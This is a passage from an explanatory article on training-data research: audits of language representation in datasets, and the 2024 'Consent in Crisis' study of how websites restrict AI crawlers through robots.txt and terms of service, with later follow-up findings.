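Here *p_kl* is the share of people in country *k* who speak language *l*. If 90% of a country's people speak a language found in 100 datasets, and 40% speak another found in ten, the country scores 90 + 4 = 94. English-speaking and western European countries scored highest. The measure probably overstates how well many other countries are represented, since a Spanish-language dataset made entirely in Spain also raises Mexico's score.

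The second audit followed the change over time and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For *n* languages with amounts of data *x*, it is

*G* = Σ_i Σ_j |*x_i* − *x_j*| / (2*n*² × mean of *x*)

A Gini coefficient of 0 means that every language has the same amount of data, and values near 1 mean that one language has almost all of it. If a field has 90 hours of speech in English and 10 in Swahili, the coefficient is 0.4. If it later has 900 hours in English, 90 in Swahili and 10 in Quechua, the coefficient rises to 0.59. The field has added a third language and has nine times as much Swahili, but the coefficient is higher because English grew so much in absolute terms.

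The audit covered 608 languages overall. The number of languages and countries represented rose, but their relative representation had not improved significantly since 2013. Like all the findings in the two audits, this one applies only to public datasets. Companies that train the leading models also use private data, and some may have paid for much more speech and text in neglected languages than they have released.

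## Website consent to AI training: the 2024 studies and what followed

A developer can follow a dataset's licence and still train on pages whose owners object. Brannon worked on this problem in two 2024 papers. The first, from April, compared tools for recording where data comes from and what its creators permit. The second, from July, measured how much websites had restricted crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically.

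### The case for a provenance standard

In April 2024, *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) argued that there were many partial remedies for poorly documented training data, but no complete system. This version added Katy Gero of Harvard, so Brannon is fourth of eight authors. Longpre and colleagues presented it as a spotlight poster at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

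One of their examples was LAION-5B, a popular collection of captioned images that went offline after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Developers can't reliably remove the effects of specific training data from a finished model, so a mistake like this is hard to undo. Companies also have a reason not to disclose their sources, because doing so makes lawsuits more likely.

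The paper compares these remedies:

| Remedy | Example | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in the file itself | C2PA, backed by Adobe and Microsoft | A verifiable origin for an image or recording | Little on copyright, privacy or compilations |
| Website opt-outs | robots.txt | Refusals that software can read | Crude choices, and developers can ignore them |
| Consent registries | Spawning's Do Not Train Registry | Consent from creators, not web hosts | Slow to compile |
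| Documentation standards | Data Nutrition Label, with 55 questions | Detail on how a dataset was made | Uneven adoption and accuracy |
| Dataset libraries | Common Crawl, Hugging Face, the Data Provenance Initiative | Information on many datasets in one place | None is broad, detailed and accurate at once |

Brannon and his co-authors wanted to connect these tools rather than replace them. They thought a shared standard should cover every medium, let people check its claims, and leave room for new kinds of information. They also thought it should keep crediting the original sources when someone repackages a dataset, and structure its records so that software could work out which conditions apply when someone merges datasets.

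They asked developers to publish their sources, or at least summary statistics where confidentiality mattered. They also asked data creators to record what they consent to, and suggested that researchers make disclosure a condition of publication. They asked governments to pay for some of the work and to consider legal protection for companies that disclose their data. The last proposal is the most interesting because it addresses the reason for the secrecy. It would also be the hardest to design, since protecting a company that admits to using someone's work could leave the creator with less recourse.

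The authors warned that a burdensome standard could hurt small developers and strengthen large ones. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) restated their argument for policymakers in a June brief.

### How the July study measured restrictions

A robots.txt file is a short list of instructions to crawlers. For example:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
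```

The first two lines are a request for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, to stay off the whole site. The last two are a request for all other crawlers to skip the search pages. Crawlers can ignore the file. The format dates from the 1990s, long before anyone collected pages to train chatbots, and it identifies crawlers by name, not purpose. A site owner who wants to refuse AI training therefore has to list every relevant crawler or turn away all crawlers, including those of search engines.

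For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied the websites behind three public text corpora: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. All three derive from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. Brannon is sixth of 49 authors. The team used two samples, which together make up the study's 14,000 domains:

- The head sample has about 3,950 domains. It combines the 2,000 that supply the most tokens to each corpus.
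- The random sample has 10,000 of the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three corpora. People labelled 2,000 of these by hand.

The team then used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the terms into categories, with precision and recall of 85% to 92% on pages the team had labelled itself.

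For robots.txt, the main measure was

restricted share = tokens from sites that fully bar at least one listed organisation's crawler / all tokens

The list covered Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine. Here is how the measure would work for an invented corpus of 1,000 tokens:

| Site | Tokens | robots.txt | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
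| Newspaper | 600 | Bars only GPTBot | Yes |
| Forum | 250 | Bars one private directory | No |
| Shop | 100 | No file | No |
| Blog | 50 | Bars every crawler | Yes |

The restricted share is 650/1,000, or 65%. But Anthropic's crawler could still visit every site except the blog, so it would lose only 5% of the tokens.

### Restrictions by April 2024

In the full corpora, the restricted share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. In the head sample, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The team observed the head sites directly and used the random sample to estimate the rest of each corpus. Most of the change came soon after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers in 2023, which let site owners block those crawlers specifically.

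The abstract of *Consent in Crisis* describes at least 28% of C4's most critical sources as "fully restricted from use". Open Future, a policy group, repeated the claim in similar words in its 2024 notice of the study, also titled *Consent in Crisis*. The claim is stronger than what the team measured. Sites that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens in the head of C4, compared with 13.3% for sites that barred Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Site owners were mostly refusing OpenAI, and less famous developers could still collect nearly everything.

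Terms of service were more restrictive, placing some restriction on 45% to 55% of tokens in the full corpora, but these estimates are much less certain. The team's more detailed figure for RefinedWeb is 52.8%, plus or minus 30.3 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 23% to 83%.

### Brannon's part: comparing robots.txt with terms of service

The contribution statement lists Brannon and Longpre as joint leads on the comparison of robots.txt with terms of service and on the analysis of web domain characteristics. They led the visualisations with Naana Obeng-Marnu and Nikhil Singh. Brannon also helped design and check the annotations.

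The comparison covers the head of C4. This table groups the study's categories and gives each combination's share of tokens:

| robots.txt | Terms bar crawling | Terms set other limits | Terms set no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restriction | 11.3% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Partial restriction | 13.3% | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| No restriction | 35.1% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

Longpre and colleagues write that many websites have anti-crawling terms but no robots.txt file (35.1%), or a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms of service (20.3%, the sum of 6.3% and 14.0%). Both figures are shares of tokens, not websites. The descriptions also seem slightly inaccurate, because the same paper reports that by 2024 almost no sites in this sample lacked a robots.txt file or terms. The figures probably include sites that had both documents but set no relevant limits in one of them.

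The first mismatch is more serious because a crawler that checked only robots.txt could collect much of the text that sites' terms barred it from crawling. Sites whose terms barred crawling supplied about 60% of the tokens, but less than a fifth of that text came from sites that also had a full restriction in robots.txt. The 20.3% figure is weaker evidence of conflict, since more than two-thirds of it involves partial restrictions, and a site can block crawlers from a few directories and still have permissive terms without any contradiction.

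The terms also may not reflect what the owners want. In the same sample, sites that barred Google's search crawler supplied only 1.0% of the tokens. Most owners whose terms forbade crawling evidently let Google crawl their sites anyway, so some of these clauses may be standard legal wording.

Some mismatches arise because robots.txt cannot express conditions that a site can write in its terms, as when a recipe site may want to allow university research but refuse commercial use. Other mismatches are mistakes. About 4.5% of websites barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic said it did not use, but did not bar its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

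### Brannon's part: what kinds of site supply the data

The analysis of domain characteristics compares the sites that supply the most text with ordinary sites. Its percentages are shares of domains, averaged across the three corpora. A site could belong to more than one category.

| Feature | Top 2,000 domains | Random domains |
|---|---|---|
| News and periodicals | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Organisation or personal site | 12.7% | 71.2% |
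| Social media and forums | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Encyclopedia or database | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| Paywall | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Advertisements | 53.2% | 5.4% |
| Restrictive robots.txt | 26.5% | 3.4% |
| Restrictive terms | 51.2% | 15.7% |

Half of the sites in the head sample were news outlets or other periodicals, which helps explain why restrictions were so much more common there. Many of these sites depend on subscriptions and advertising, so they have a reason to refuse free copying. By April 2024, nearly 45% of the news tokens in the head sample came from sites that fully barred at least one AI crawler, up from 3% a year earlier. The analysis doesn't separate the effect of being a news site from that of having a paywall or advertisements, because these features tend to occur together.

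If developers obey the restrictions, new corpora will contain less news and forum discussion and more text from shops and company websites. The loss would be smaller than the head sample suggests, since news supplied only about 12% to 23% of the tokens in the full corpora. But the lost text would be recent, edited writing that other sites can't easily replace.

The study's main charts show the restrictions month by month and mark the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the new crawlers, which makes the sudden change in 2023 easy to see. The chart that compares organisations uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1% to 10% looks as large as one from 10% to 100%. This keeps the small percentages visible but makes OpenAI's lead look smaller than it is.

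### The authors' position and the objections to it

Brannon and his co-authors wanted signals that let site owners choose how others use their pages, not just which crawlers may visit. An owner could then allow search engines, non-commercial AI or systems that credit their sources, and refuse everything else. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* raises the same problem of restricting one type of crawler without interfering with others.

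The group was particularly worried about nonprofits and researchers. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl's archive, but sites that barred its crawler supplied 13.3% of the tokens in the head of C4. *Consent in Crisis* also depended on Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, so this kind of research will become harder if more sites refuse archives. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) offers some support for the concern. Among the domains it tracked, 71 had begun barring all crawlers since November 2022, while 43 had begun barring GPTBot.

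"Consent in Crisis" does not say that developers must obey every restriction. It does "not prescribe legal or ethical answers", and it acknowledges that the public's interest in study and non-commercial use may sometimes outweigh a site's refusal. Longpre and Mahari discussed the study on The Stack Overflow Podcast. Brannon does not appear to have given an interview about it, so his position is on record only through the joint papers.

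Robots.txt is voluntary, so restricted tokens may still end up in a model. The 2024 study's predictions are explicitly conditional on developers respecting the restrictions or courts enforcing them. Later evidence suggests that compliance is inconsistent. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment on researchers' own servers in which compliance varied by type of bot. The 2024 study is therefore better evidence of site owners' wishes than of how much data developers have lost.

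Site owners also often do not hold the rights to the content on their sites. A forum can bar AI crawlers even if some of the users who wrote its posts do not mind, or allow crawlers even if some users object. "Consent in Crisis" acknowledges this too, and replies that people rely on robots.txt and terms of service because they are practical. That is reasonable for a measurement study, but the "consent" in the title therefore refers to the consent of website administrators.

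The breakdown by organisation largely resolves another possible objection, that a whole site should not count as restricted because it bars one crawler. At least one developer has also adopted nearly the same rule. The team behind *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, removed a website's content if the site had blocked any AI crawler on the team's list. It applied the blocks retroactively, to pages that crawlers had already collected. It is unsettled whether developers have to do this. The question matters a great deal for a corpus like C4, which dates from April 2019, because without retroactive removal the restrictions reduce future crawls but leave existing copies intact.

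### The 2025 forecasts and the position in 2026

Ariel Lee led the team's forecast of the restrictions for April 2025, which used a standard statistical model that projects a series from its recent values, recent errors and any repeating pattern. The team expected robots.txt restrictions to rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points in the full corpora and 7 to 11 points in the head sample, and terms of service restrictions to rise by another 6 to 10 points in the full corpora. The model had 100 months of data, but most of the rise in robots.txt restrictions came in the last ten or so, which left little to base a forecast on.

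Later studies measured different things, so they don't directly test these numbers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) counted websites rather than tokens. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the top million sites fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl and 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot. Blocking of GPTBot had grown since 2023, while blocking of Google's search crawler had stayed flat.

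*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the 50 largest domains in a dataset of images and captions. Sites that fully barred GPTBot supplied about 47% of the samples from those domains. This fits the 2024 finding that restrictions are concentrated among the biggest sources, although 50 domains are a narrow group.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* also summarises research on popular sites that found an initial surge in rules for AI crawlers, then slower growth. The 2024 forecasts had likewise been for smaller increases than the previous year's. Their direction therefore looks right, but the size of the predicted increases remains unconfirmed.

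Site owners have also begun to distinguish between uses. In the 2025 count of the top million sites, only 6.5% blocked the crawler that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, well below the figure for GPTBot. Some news outlets blocked every popular AI crawler except that of a company they had a licensing deal with. These outlets may be using blocks to negotiate deals rather than to refuse access permanently.

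Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, has introduced a line for robots.txt that lets sites state separate preferences for search, AI training and the use of pages as input to AI systems. It said it would add the line to the files it manages for customers. The line is close to what Brannon and his co-authors had asked for, but crawlers can still ignore it. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol for payment as well as consent.

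There is still no agreement on what an opt-out should mean. Longpre and colleagues contributed *Consent in Crisis* to a workshop on the subject for internet standards engineers. The workshop report, published by the RFC Editor, notes the growing use of opt-out controls but records disagreement over their implications.
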